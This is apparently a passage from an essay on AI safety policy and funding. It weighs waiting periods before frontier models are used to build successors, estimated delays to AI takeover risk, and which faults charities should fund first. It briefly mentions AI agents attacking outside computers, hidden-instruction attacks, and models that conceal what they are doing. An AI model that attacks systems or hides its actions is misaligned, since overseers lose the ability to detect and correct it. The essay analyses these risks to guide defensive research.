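Slow adoption protects people best against harms that depend on adoption. A hospital that doesn't use an AI system can't suffer from its mistakes. But OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, and that didn't depend on other organisations adopting them. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to be widely available, so criminals could use them before most businesses have reorganised around them.

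The dispute is partly about whether AI can speed up its own development. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents had written. They see a growing gap between tasks with answers a computer can check, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended work. Amodei, by contrast, believes AI has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026 by helping to build its successors. Both could be right if developers can turn enough of their research into tasks a computer can check.

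A funder can act without knowing whether takeoff will be fast. Suppose it gives a fast takeoff only a 10 per cent chance and can spend $100 million on early research. If, in a fast takeoff, the research would lower the risk of a $50 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand, it is worth $500 million on average, five times its cost. But nobody knows how to measure that reduction in risk, and if it were only one in a million, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

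Kapoor and colleagues would also spend the money differently. They regard alignment as only one of many defences and call resilience, the ability of society to withstand attacks and accidents, the most neglected. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer whether the cause is a rogue AI, a criminal or a faulty update. No single seller profits from such preparations, so commercial pressure is unlikely to get them funded, whatever the pace of change.

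### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants to lengthen *I* by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes speed limits, outside testing and compulsory risk assessments, but rejects a pause. Under the speed limits, a developer that had built a much more capable model would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026), Amodei also thinks legal liability is not enough to make AI safe and wants regulation as well.

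Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The second delay would lengthen Gan's takeoff from 18 months to between 21.5 and 23. A fix that took 21 months would then be just in time, but one that took three years would still be more than a year late.

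The delay is short because the developer can keep using its previous model for research during the wait. Anthropic has promised to adopt a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more model generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous AI. On that assumption, the 14-day waits would total at most 84 days. Lifland expects the actual effect to be two to four weeks, depending on the milestone.

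Stronger limits would provide more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, which they still think is too short a delay to prevent an AI takeover.

Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Gan's companion paper includes a rule that makes developers do their research with 21-month-old models, which delays progress by up to a year. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by nearly 17 percentage points, because the developer spends longer running dangerous models. Amodei likewise says the question about slowing down was always what to do with the time. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait is too short to recruit and train people for that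 research, so somebody has to pay them before the wait begins.

### Which work needs money first

The timing condition gives different answers for different kinds of fault:

| Type of problem | Example | Time until pressure (*W*) | Time to fix (*B*) | What to pay for early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users notice it and a fix exists | extreme flattery | days | days | little |
| Users notice it but no full fix exists | hidden instructions | almost none | years | basic research |
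| It harms outsiders and a fix exists | sexualised images | months or years | days or weeks | evidence that brings pressure sooner |
| Almost nobody notices it | a model that conceals what it is doing | until a visible failure | unknown | detection, then repair |
| The first visible harm may be a disaster | help with a terrorist attack | too late | unknown | prevention and resilience |

A charity should usually leave developers to fix faults that annoy customers. The exception is a fault that customers hate but nobody knows how to fix, because companies tend to pay for whatever makes the next product good enough to sell. For example, a developer has reason to pay for filters that stop most hidden instructions. But a new design that reliably separates instructions from the text a model reads might take years and help every competitor, so no single developer has enough reason to pay for it.

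When a fix already exists, paying scientists to invent another one does little good. xAI, for instance, could have blocked its model from undressing women in photographs from the beginning. Money helps more if it shortens *W*, for example by paying outsiders to count the images or test the product and publish the results. In 1984, DuPont's neighbours needed someone to test their water far more than they needed a better furnace.

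Early money should go first to concealed faults. Customers can't ask for a repair to a fault they can't see, and a developer that looks for one may find a reason to delay its own product. The first step should be detecting these faults, because a reliable test would let customers, insurers and regulators demand a fix. The market could then handle part of the problem, and charities could spend their money on something else.

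For disasters without a warning, the condition rules out waiting, but not every project aimed at them deserves money now. Training researchers, building tests and preparing hospitals can begin before anyone knows what the dangerous system will look like. Work that depends on the details of a particular model is better left until that model exists, with money set aside so that it can start within days.
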